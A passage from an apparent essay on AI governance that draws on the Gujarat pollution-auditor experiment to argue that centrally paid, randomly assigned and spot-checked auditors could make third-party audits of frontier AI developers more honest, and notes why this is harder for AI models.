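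An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changes like these can work. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and measured some of the pollution again to check their reports. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could also pay AI auditors from a central fund, perhaps financed by a levy on developers. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier model. Checking the auditors' reports would be harder too, because a second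 team can't measure a model's danger as easily as smoke.
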